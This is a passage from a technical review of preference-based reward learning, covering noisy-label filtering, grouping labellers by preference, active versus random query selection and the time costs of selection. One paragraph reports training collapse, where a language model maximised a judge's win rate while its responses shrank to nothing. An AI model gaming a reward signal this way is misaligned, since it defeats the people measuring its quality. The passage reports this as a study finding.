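An untrained reward model also can't be used to separate good labels from bad ones. RIME builds on PEBBLE, in which the agent starts by exploring. Cheng and colleagues use this exploration to train the reward model to predict how unfamiliar each state is, which they call a warm start.

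They compared RIME with several other methods, using a simulated labeller that gave wrong answers at random. The table shows average results when 30% of the answers were wrong, as total reward for the walking tasks and success rates for the other two:

| Method | Walker walk | Quadruped walk | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE, dropping up to 30% of labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
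| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The simple rule in the middle row achieved much of the improvement, although it had the advantage of a limit that matched the true error rate.

RIME's filter depended on its warm start. With 10% wrong answers on Walker walk, the full method scored 909, while filtering and flipping without the warm start scored 688. That was below the 749 for plain PEBBLE, although the results varied by more than 100 between runs. Filtering also could not make up for the information lost to wrong answers. With 500 labels, RIME's score on this task fell from 909 to 493 when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, and doubling the number of labels raised it only to 741.

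*TREND* (2025) describes a related method for labels from vision-language models, up to 40% of which can be wrong. It trains three reward models that select reliable labels for one another, and adds a few expert demonstrations. Using three models makes one model's errors less likely to reinforce themselves.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. With 100 of their labels, RIME learned consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the labels conflicted with a reward function written by experts. The researchers count these disagreements as errors, but the students may have judged some flips by different standards.

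*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports even higher rates for two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, in which human labels contradicted the reference reward 60% and 55% of the time. It attributes this to the quality of the labels. But random guessing would contradict the reference only about half the time, so a rate of 60% suggests people were judging something the reward function doesn't measure.

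### Mistakes that follow a pattern

RIME's main tests used labelling mistakes that were equally likely on every pair. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on three simulated tasks with eight kinds of mistake that depend on the pair. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the agent did worse than with evenly spread mistakes in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and mistake type.

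With 30% of labels wrong on a running task, RIME's average score was 182 when the mistakes fell on the pairs to which the reward model gave the closest scores, and 473 when they were spread evenly. When two scores are close, the loss is similar whichever way the pair is labelled. If the model predicts A with probability 0.52, the loss is 0.65 for a label of A and 0.73 for B, so both pass the filter. On Walker walk, however, RIME coped better with these mistakes than with evenly spread ones at error rates of 10% to 30%.

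Methods without a filter often matched or beat RIME. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons on the running task, 63% on Walker walk and 56% on Quadruped walk.

Some patterned mistakes do little harm, though. When a small vision-language model judged attempts to balance a pole on a cart, 46% of its answers were wrong, but the trained agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of mistakes was spread evenly. The model mostly made mistakes on nearly identical images, so the agent could still learn from its other answers to keep the pole upright. An error rate alone therefore doesn't show how badly a dataset needs cleaning.

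### Checking labels against trusted models

A filter that learns from the labels it is checking can absorb their errors. Researchers who work on language models often use models trained on other data instead. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained a language model directly on each cleaned dataset, and a separate reward model scored its answers. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

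| Treatment of the labels | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove those that most of six public reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the same labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove those that a language model rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove those that fit worst with models trained on the same dataset | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |

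Removing labels by a majority vote of six reward models gave the highest score on all four datasets. Some of the gain may come from preferences those six models share with the reward model that did the scoring. Flipping the same labels was worse than no cleaning on three of the datasets. If 40 out of 100 flagged labels are wrong, flipping all 100 corrects 40 but makes the other 60 wrong, whereas removing them introduces no new errors.

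Working in two stages, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used models to check 40 million pairs of language-model answers from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels under strict rules, using search engines and running code where necessary. In each of the eight rounds that followed, the researchers tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs and retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each one it got wrong. Language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and the researchers trained the reward model on the results. This stage produced about a million pairs.

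The second stage used no human labour and had two consistency filters. The first kept labels that matched the predictions of the best reward model from the first stage, and sent the other pairs to the language models. The second used a "gold" reward model, trained only on human-checked labels. It kept labels that matched the gold model's predictions and also matched the output of either the language models or the best reward model.

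To test the cleaning, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on different versions of the data from an early pool of 16 million pairs. These are average benchmark scores at the start and after the eight cycles:

| Training data | Start | After eight cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus flipped labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |
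| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, plus flipped labels | 70.5 | 74.5 |

Adding another 12 million uncleaned pairs in the second stage did not raise the score above that of the initial model, so cleaning mattered more than quantity. Most of the benefit of cleaning, however, depended on human guidance. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while labels made under the full rules raised it by 3.2 points. Some of the improvement therefore came from better labelling rather than filtering.

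Flipping worked here because the filter was accurate. People who checked samples of the results agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of their flips. With an older reward model as the filter, people agreed with only 69% of the kept labels and 57% of the flips, so 43% of its flips would have made a label worse.

### Influence functions

A label can also be judged by its effect on other predictions. An influence function estimates how giving a training example more weight would change the loss on a validation example, one that the researchers trust and keep out of training:

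Influence = − (gradient of validation loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training loss)

Each gradient is the rate at which a loss changes with the model's parameters, and H is the curvature of the total training loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, the validation gradient is 1, the training gradient is −2 and H is 4. The influence is then −1 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.5. Because the influence is positive, giving this training example more weight would increase the validation loss, so the example is a candidate for removal.

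Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied influence functions to about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. The Hessian, H, is far too large to calculate for a whole language model, so they used only the 0.12% of parameters they were training. They averaged each example's influence over 100 validation pairs, removed the examples with the most harmful influence and retrained the reward model from the start.

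Removing 10% of the examples gave the largest gain in accuracy, 1.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as keeping everything. The experiment used one small dataset and left out the posts that the summaries described, so it is a weak test of the method. The method also assumes that the validation answers are correct and represent everyone whose preferences matter, which is a strong assumption for a set of only 100 pairs.

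### Why a flagged label may be correct

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125,334 of the 321,600 samples (39%) in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of human preferences, may have noisy labels. The rate was 48% for SHP but under 4% for HelpSteer, both of which were also labelled by people.

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. A conflict can have any of the four causes in the table at the start of this section. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples only as "potentially" noisy, and they don't report having people check them.

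The form of the data may also create false alarms. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single answers rather than pairs. If a good answer is labelled "bad" because it lost to a better one, a program that checks the answer alone may flag the label even though the original comparison was correct.

Their own method, SelectiveRM, works differently. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one set of items with another, and here it matches labels with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching label i with prediction j is:

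Cost = squared distance between the embeddings of the two texts + loss of label i under prediction j

Suppose an answer is labelled "good", but the model gives very similar answers only a 10% chance of being good. The loss is 2.30, compared with 0.11 for a "bad" label. The method has to match only a set share of the labels, such as 80%, so it can leave out high-loss labels like this one. The reward model doesn't learn from the labels left out.

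The method assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. One wrong digit can ruin a mathematical answer while barely changing its embedding, so a correct label could look suspicious. The researchers also acknowledge that the method may fail if the errors are systematic.

They flipped some of the labels in three datasets that had few flagged labels, then tested the method on them. With 20% flipped, the method reduced the squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063, and it had a lower squared error than 15 other denoising methods on all three datasets. The experiments show that the method can limit the effect of artificial mistakes, but they don't measure how many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong.

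### Selection looks for what filters discard

Selecting comparisons by uncertainty favors answers that would change the reward model, but filtering by agreement tends to discard those answers, so the two steps can work against each other.

Whether filtering removes real disagreement between labellers depends on the filter. Suppose labellers are evenly divided over whether A or B is better. If the model gives each a 50% chance, both labels have a loss of 0.69 and pass a filter like RIME's with a threshold of 2.11. But if the model gives A a 51% chance, a filter that keeps only the labels the model favours will keep every A and drop every B. Retraining on what remains then makes the model confident that A is better.

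Even RIME's milder filter can discard the most useful answers. In the earlier example, where the ensemble members gave A probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.31, an answer of A would nearly rule out two of the members. The average prediction is 0.11, so A has a loss of 2.21, just over the threshold. If a filter drops every A, only B can remain, so the query provides no information.

Keeping every surprising answer isn't safe either. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 11% of labellers prefer A on such pairs, and that labellers press the wrong key 10% of the time. About 19% of the answers will be A, and nearly half of those will be slips. If the same person answers A again when asked a second time, the chance that they prefer A rises from 53% to 91%. Asking again is therefore often more useful than automatically keeping or dropping the first answer.

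Some systems already work this way. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses thresholds like RIME's to sort labels from a vision-language model, but sends people a sample of the uncertain labels that fall between the thresholds. Liu and colleagues look for pairs similar to those the reward model gets wrong and relabel them instead of dropping them.

Cheng and colleagues chose their queries by ensemble disagreement and still found that filtering helped, so the conflict between selection and filtering doesn't always outweigh the benefit. But their simulated labeller was as likely to make mistakes on easy pairs as on hard ones. People make more mistakes on close pairs, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this can weaken the filter. Neither group compared different selection rules with and without a filter, so the size of the conflict is unknown.

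### When a minority looks like noise

Suppose 19 out of 20 labellers prefer a fast delivery robot and one prefers a smooth ride. A single reward model trained on all their answers will give the smooth ride about a 5% chance of being preferred. Each of that one labeller's answers then has a loss of about 3.0, so RIME's filter would drop them at either threshold in the earlier example. Training without those answers raises the model's predicted probability that people prefer speed even further. Repeated queries would not flag this labeller, because their answers are consistent.

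We can tell whether a person slipped or has a different preference from several surprising answers, but not from one. Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's answers a 20% chance and another gives each an 80% chance. If both models were equally plausible at first, one answer makes the second model 80% likely to be the right one for that person, and ten such answers raise the odds in its favour to about a million to one.

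Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use this principle to group people by preference. Their method, PREC, first learns a shared representation of movement without using any labels, so wrong labels can't distort it. It then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that best explains their labels.
2. Retrain each reward model mainly on the labels of the people assigned to it, with a small weight on everyone else's so that small groups don't overfit.

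The researchers tested PREC with 30 simulated users on four movement tasks. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. They compared PREC with a single reward model for everyone, a separate model for each user, and other methods. With three or five groups and no altered labels, PREC gave the highest average satisfaction on every task. It also did best for the least satisfied 30% of users, whose preferences a shared model is most likely to miss. The results were broadly similar when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

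Separate models did worse because each had too few labels, while a group can pool its members' answers and average out their mistakes. But the designer has to choose the number of groups, and a minority smaller than the smallest group will be absorbed into a larger one. The users in the experiment were programs that labelled single clips, so the results don't show how well the method would group real people by their comparisons. A group could also form around a shared misunderstanding. People who misread the instructions and consistently choose the worse clip would give the same answers as people who want the opposite of everyone else, and the designer could tell the two apart only by asking them.

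## Whether selected comparisons beat random ones

Selecting comparisons takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if the reward model learns more from the selected pairs than from the same number of random pairs. Many experiments do not show whether it does. For example, the ranking of batch methods did not include random selection, and the main tests of DUO compared it with complete training methods that differed from it in more than their queries.

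### What a fair test needs

A fair test of query selection changes only the rule that picks the queries. Both versions draw from the same pool, or from pools built the same way if the agent keeps producing new behaviour, and train the reward model and the policy identically. Comparing QPA with PEBBLE is not a fair test because QPA also changes how the policy is trained.

Both versions also need the same label budget, and researchers have to define what counts against it. In SPEAR's drawer-opening test, the labeller declined far more of the random queries, so an equal number of queries would have produced far fewer answers for the random version. Counting every query shown is usually fairer when the labeller's time is the limit, because watching two clips takes time even if the labeller skips the pair.

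Training results can also vary widely with the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Suppose that success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across seeds. With five runs per method, the difference between two methods' average success rates has a standard error of 15 × √(2/5), or about 9.5 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take 50 runs per method.

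Researchers should evaluate both the reward model and the final policy, since one can improve without the other. They should draw the held-out pairs for testing the reward model at random, because pairs chosen by the selection rule would measure only how well the model does on the kind of pair it was trained on.

### Why random choice is a strong baseline

Suppose a fraction q of the pairs in a pool are equally useful for training and the rest are useless. Random selection then needs 1/q labels on average to find a useful pair, while a perfect selection rule needs one. If q is 5%, the perfect rule needs a twentieth as many labels as random selection. If q is 60%, it saves 40% of the labels, and a real rule saves less because it sometimes selects useless pairs.

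In a varied pool, q tends to be high, and random choice covers the common kinds of behaviour without anyone having to measure the pairs first. Fifty random queries have only a 0.5% chance of missing a kind that appears in 10% of the pairs, but about a 61% chance of missing one that appears in 1%. Selection therefore helps most when an important kind of behaviour is rare.

Random sampling also does not rely on the reward model's own predictions, which are poor early in training. A random sample contains each kind of pair in about the same proportion as the pool, whereas a selected set can consist mostly of difficult or unusual pairs.

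### The first controls

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared selected pairs with random ones. Their usual method was to draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, predict the answers with an ensemble of three reward models, and keep the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. In one control, they changed only the selection, picking pairs at random. In another, they also replaced the ensemble with a single reward model. Comparing the two controls shows what the ensemble contributes apart from selection. They ran each version five times on simulated robot tasks, with 700 simulated labels, and three times on Atari games, with about 5,500.

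On some tasks, choosing comparisons by disagreement made the agent perform worse than choosing them at random. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and suggested that future methods estimate how valuable each answer would be. Their controls measured only the agent's true reward, so they do not show whether the reward model itself became less accurate.

Four years later, Lee and colleagues compared random choice with five other selection rules on Quadruped, a task with a simulated four-legged robot. The two uncertainty rules did best, and greedy k-centre coverage did no better than random choice. The coverage rule measured distance between raw recorded states, which may not reflect what makes one segment better than another.

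The researchers also varied the labeller. The versions that declared ties or skipped queries used a threshold that rose as the agent improved:

Threshold = 0.1 × (steps in a segment / steps in an episode) × average reward per episode

Suppose the agent earns a total reward of 400 over an episode of 1,000 steps, so a 50-step segment is worth 20 on average. The threshold is then 2. One labeller declares a tie if the two segments differ by less than 2, and the other skips the query if both segments are worth less than 2.

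On Quadruped, agents learned more from a labeller who declared ties or skipped queries than from one who always chose the segment with the higher reward. Forced choices may exaggerate small differences. If two segments are worth 20.0 and 20.1, a labeller who always chooses gives the same answer as for 20 and 40, while a tie trains the reward model to give the two segments similar scores. Christiano and colleagues had also found ties informative, as long as they were not too common.

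The uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules and still led to higher rewards. That seems to conflict with the SPEAR test, where choosing by mutual information alone did only slightly better than choosing at random. But the labeller on Quadruped correctly marked close pairs as ties, whereas the SPEAR labeller often declined to judge them or made mistakes. Uncertain pairs may be a good choice only when the labeller can recognise and report a tie.

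Lee and colleagues compared the selection rules on this one task, so their result does not overturn the mixed findings from 2017. They also tried asking more of the queries early or late in training, but in most environments neither schedule did much better than spreading the queries evenly.

### Tasks on which any reward will do

A test of selection needs a task on which a better reward model leads to a better policy. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that many standard tasks do not meet this condition. The paper introduced OPRL, which, like CLARIFY, learns offline from a fixed set of recordings. The researchers took 17 such datasets and replaced the true reward with a constant or with zero. These are some of the resulting scores, averaged over three runs:

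| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot, expert recordings | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 |
| Hopper robot, medium-quality recordings | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

The two robots did about as well without a meaningful reward because of how the agent learns. The algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, copies the recorded actions and gives each one a weight:

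Weight = exp((R − V) / β)

R is the total reward that followed the action, V is the total that the algorithm expects from that state, and β controls how much the difference matters. If every reward is zero, R − V is zero and every weight is 1, so the agent copies all the actions equally. If the actions came from an expert, this is enough for the agent to behave like one. A positive constant reward can also be informative, because it favours recordings that last longer, and a recording may end early when the robot falls.

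A high score on such a dataset is no evidence that the queries were good. Shin and colleagues therefore compared selection rules on five tasks where the uninformative rewards had done clearly worse. A simulated labeller gave perfect answers. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs after ten rounds of queries, and the policy's score on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward:

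| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, disagreement | Policy, random | Policy, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 87% | 92% | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | 69% | 78% | 72 | 86 |
| Half-cheetah, random recordings | 87% | 94% | 96 | 114 |
| Highway merging | 84% | 88% | 110 | 89 |
| Kitchen tasks | 98% | 99% | 80 | 105 |

Choosing comparisons by disagreement gave a more accurate reward model than random choice on all five tasks, but a better policy on only four. On highway merging, accuracy was four percentage points higher but the policy's score was 21 lower. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but their own results contradict this. Choosing by disagreement based on dropout did worse than random choice on four of the five tasks, consistent with Zhou and Biyik's finding that dropout did not help.

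There are also reasons to doubt the four wins. On the medium maze, the lead of 15 points shrinks to less than 1 when the researchers use the interquartile mean, which gives extreme runs less weight. When they trained the policy with a different algorithm, conservative Q-learning, random choice won by 87 to 55 on the small maze and by 41 to 33 on the medium maze. Mutual information scored 100 and 115 with this algorithm, although it had only matched random choice on the medium maze with the first one. The best selection rule can therefore depend on which algorithm later trains the policy.

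On the half-cheetah task, selecting comparisons by disagreement gained the most over random choice when the ensemble started with 50 random labels, and less with 25 or 100. The researchers suggest that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble and that 100 are enough for a good reward model without selection.

Six people then answered 100 random queries each about the medium maze. The researchers trained on 15 answers from each person, picked either at random or by disagreement. Random choice averaged 119.8 and disagreement 117.3, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When they combined all 600 answers and again picked 15, random choice scored 122.5 and disagreement 122.6. They attribute the change to the larger pool, which offers more answers to choose from. That is plausible, but the differences are too small to confirm it.

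### From trajectories to written responses

In work on language models, a written response plays the part of a trajectory. The prompt is the starting situation, and each word or piece of a word that the model writes is an action. Recent studies of selection often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of response y to prompt x through the policy itself:

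r(x, y) = β × ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to the response, and π₀ is the probability from the starting model. If β is 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely gets a reward of 0.3. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the usual loss, so preferred responses become more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model.

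### Choosing among the responses of 30 models

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models from 12 families respond to each prompt, which gave 435 possible pairs. Their system chose one pair, and another language model judged it by scoring both responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities. After each batch, an ensemble updated its estimates of how good the responses were and its uncertainty about those estimates.

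To see how the selection rules differ, suppose that the ensemble estimates the rewards of three responses as 3 ± 0.5 for A, 2.5 ± 1.5 for B and −1 ± 0.5 for C. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a range of plausible probabilities for each pair:

| Pair | Lowest chance that the first response wins | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 18% | 92% |
| A against C | 95% | 99.3% |
| B against C | 82% | 99.6% |

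InfoMax, a pure uncertainty rule, chooses A and B because their range is the widest. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules in the paper, chooses B and C, the pair with the highest upper figure. That figure is the largest plausible gap in quality, so the rule can select uncertain responses like B. The other new rule, DRTS, draws random plausible rewards for the responses and pairs a response that comes out highest with one that comes out lowest. An older rule, DTS, pairs two responses that each come out highest in separate draws, so it would often choose A and B.

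The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from the same prompts. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on it with DPO, and separately trained a standard reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, as an average of four benchmarks for the policy and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model:

| Rule | Responses to judge per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
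|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best response against worst | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference in score as significant if it is at least 0.008 for the policy or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random choice on both measures. InfoMax produced a worse policy than random choice and a reward model about as good. Always preferring a large Qwen model's response to a small one's required no judging and produced the best policy, but by far the worst reward model.

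Policies trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the new rules did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The researchers therefore report that their method can match or beat earlier ones with as little as one sixth of the labels. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a complete dataset without active selection. Reward models did comparatively well with random pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that variety matters more there than a large gap in quality.

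Over half of DRTS's lead over random choice in the policy average came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, although DRTS also led on the other three. The new rules did well on three other sets of prompts. Random choice's poor result was partly specific to DPO, since random pairs did much better with two other training algorithms, IPO and SimPO, though only in large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best with those algorithms and needed far fewer pairs.

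The researchers tuned the settings of their selection rules, which gave the rules an advantage because random choice has no settings to tune. However, the rules and random choice were applied to identical pools, so this is one of the better-controlled tests.

### Choosing among a model's own responses

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, drew their pool from the model they were training. At each step of this online version of DPO, the current model wrote the candidate responses, a judge labelled the chosen pairs, and training continued on the result. The researchers compared random pairs with one selection method that works in two stages. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates from how improbable the model's own responses are:

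Entropy ≈ −average of ln π(y | x) over the sampled responses

It then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO reward.

The tests covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of task and several judges, from a weak reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5. Each result is an average over three seeds. The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and also how far the trained model's accuracy changed on standard benchmarks of general ability. The table counts the combinations of model and judge in which each method had the higher average win rate, and those in which the model lost more than nine percentage points of benchmark accuracy on average:

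| Task | Combinations | Random won more | Selection won more | Large loss, random | Large loss, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General instructions | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Selection had no consistent advantage in win rate. Random choice did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. In the one with the largest model and the strongest judge, its win rate was 55%, compared with 49% for selection.

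The large losses came from training collapse, in which a model learns to get high scores from the judge but stops giving sensible responses. With the Beaver reward model as judge, one small model's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70%, so the win rate alone would not have revealed the collapse.

On the harmlessness task, training sometimes collapsed with randomly chosen comparisons but not with selected ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may make training less variable when a model is prone to collapse, but the evidence comes from very few runs. With random choice and the Beaver judge, the model Gemma-2B lost 9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Those figures fit two runs that lost almost nothing and one that lost about 28 points. If a third of runs collapse, three runs in a row will all avoid collapse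 by luck 30% of the time.

Selection gave the same protection in two other combinations, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the protection did not extend to general instructions. On those, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only with selection when DeBERTa was the judge, and only with random choice when the Skywork reward model was. Two smaller models got much worse with both methods.

### Choosing pairs by their effect on the model

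Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, also let the current model write the candidates but found that selection helped. Their rule scores a pair by the difference g between the gradients of its two DPO rewards, which describes how the rewards would respond to a change in the model's parameters:

Score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

V is the matrix from D-optimal design, with g in place of the feature difference ψ, so the rule favours pairs unlike those already chosen. V is updated after every choice to avoid selecting similar pairs within a batch. To save memory, the researchers calculate gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same length, because shorter responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

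The theory behind the score assumes a very wide, fully connected network and has not been fully proved for the transformers that language models use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes more generally that many selection rules rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are.

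Lin and colleagues tested the selection method ActiveDPO with three models on summarising posts and answering questions. In each round, they generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and labelled 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs. Models trained on ActiveDPO's selections produced responses with higher average rewards than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by two earlier methods, although the methods performed similarly in at least one case. The researchers expect the methods to differ less with larger models or very noisy data.

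The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the final responses, so the gain may be smaller when people judge the responses, even though the reward model was trained on human preferences. Lin and colleagues do not say how many training runs each average covers, so the effect of chance is hard to assess.

Oh and colleagues based their method on APLP, one of the earlier methods they tested. APLP also selects pairs with a large difference in DPO reward. It did well with Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B.

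Lin and colleagues also found that the best data depends on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained each copy on each of three sets of comparisons. One set was the best for the second copy and the worst for the first. A selection rule or dataset that works best for one model may therefore not work best for another.

### Why the studies disagree

The three language-model studies differ in almost every part of the test:

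| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Responses from 30 models | The current model's responses | The current model's responses, three per prompt |
| Rule | Large plausible gap in quality | Uncertain prompts, then large gap in DPO reward | Gradients unlike those already chosen |
| Training | DPO on the finished dataset | Online DPO | DPO after every 50 labels |
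| Test of the policy | Separate benchmarks | The judge's preferences and separate benchmarks | Scores from the reward model that gave the labels |
| Result | Clear gain over random | No consistent gain | Gain over random |

Melikidze and colleagues kept the pool and the training the same and changed only the rule for selecting comparisons. Selecting only for uncertainty produced a worse policy than random selection did, while selecting for large gaps produced a much better one. Whether active selection works therefore depends on the rule, even for one pool and one model.

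The rule's aim does not fully explain the disagreement, because Oh and colleagues' method also selects large gaps in its second stage, but the two studies measure the gap differently. DPO adjusts the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the labeller's choice. If the DPO reward for that choice is 3 higher than for the other response, p is 95% and the pair has about a tenth of the effect of one whose rewards are equal. Selecting pairs with large gaps in DPO reward can therefore pick ones the model has already learned. Lin and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why APLP got worse in later rounds. Melikidze and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the gap with a separate ensemble, which may detect a difference in quality that the policy has not yet learned. No experiment has tested whether this explains the different results.

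Another possible cause is how widely the responses in the pool vary in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The best and worst of three differ by 1.7, and the best and worst of 30 by 4.1. Responses from thirty models of very different ability probably also have a larger standard deviation than repeated responses from one model. Selecting pairs with large quality gaps therefore has much more room to improve on random selection in such a pool.

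Oh and colleagues propose that modern models learn so much in their initial training that random responses provide enough guidance. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Melikidze and colleagues found large gains from selection with an 8-billion-parameter model, which is bigger than any Oh and colleagues tested. If Lin and colleagues' result holds up with an independent judge, selection can also help when the pool consists of the model's own responses.

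Separating these explanations would require training the same model on both kinds of pool, with each selection rule and with random selection, over many seeds. None of the three groups did this, and all three used programs to label the comparisons.

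## What selection costs in computing and human time

A selection rule can reduce the number of labels and still make a session longer, because the labeller may have to wait while the program compares and scores the candidates.

### Where the time goes

| Stage | What the cost grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | The square of the number of trajectories and, with dynamic time warping (DTW), the square of their length | 605,790 distances for 636 trajectories and three criteria |
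| Clustering | Items × clusters for each pass of k-means; up to the square of the number of items for simple k-medoids | 19,900 distances for 200 queries |
| Scoring | Candidate queries × samples or ensemble members | 500 million predictions for 500,000 queries and 1,000 samples |
| Refitting | Answers so far × samples or ensemble members | 3,500 answers to process per pass for five networks and 700 answers |
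| Waiting | The time taken by every step that runs between answers | 30 seconds after each batch of ten |

The can-moving pool of Lyu and colleagues has 636 trajectories, which make 201,930 pairs. Each pair needs a DTW distance for each of three criteria. No trajectory lasts longer than eight seconds, or 160 frames, so each distance requires a table of at most 25,600 cells, and all the tables together have at most about 15.5 billion. A program that fills 100 million cells a second would finish in under three minutes, but a pool ten times as large could take more than four hours.

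If the pool is fixed, the program can calculate these distances before labelling starts, so nobody has to wait for them. An agent that keeps producing new behaviour creates more distances to calculate. For example, adding 100 trajectories to a pool of 636 requires another 68,550 distances per criterion.

Candidate pairs are usually scored between the labeller's answers, so the time this takes matters more to the labeller. A program can save work by running the reward model once per segment instead of once per pair, since the prediction for a pair depends only on its two segments' scores. For 1,000 segments, each ensemble member then needs 1,000 runs, followed by 499,500 quick subtractions, one for each possible pair.

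Waiting even a few seconds for each query can annoy people. In a user study with football data, reported in *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (2022), two selection methods took 2.8 and 6.1 seconds to compute each query. The delay only slightly reduced what the methods achieved in a given time, but several participants described the waiting as tough.

### When selection saves time

Suppose each label takes h seconds of the labeller's time and selection adds s seconds of waiting per query. If n_r random labels and n_a selected labels produce equally good reward models, the total times are:

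Random: n_r × h

Selected: n_a × (h + s)

Selection is faster when n_a × (h + s) < n_r × h. Dividing both sides by n_a and subtracting h gives the break-even rule:

s < h × (n_r / n_a − 1)

In the FARPLS study, people using the plain interface took 1,350 seconds to label 115 pairs, including repeats, so h was about 11.7 seconds. That figure leaves out the time the videos took to load. The table shows the longest wait that would be worthwhile at this speed:

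| Labels saved by selection | n_r / n_a | Longest worthwhile wait per query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 seconds |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.9 seconds |
| 33% | 1.5 | 5.9 seconds |
| 50% | 2 | 11.7 seconds |
| 80% | 5 | 47 seconds |

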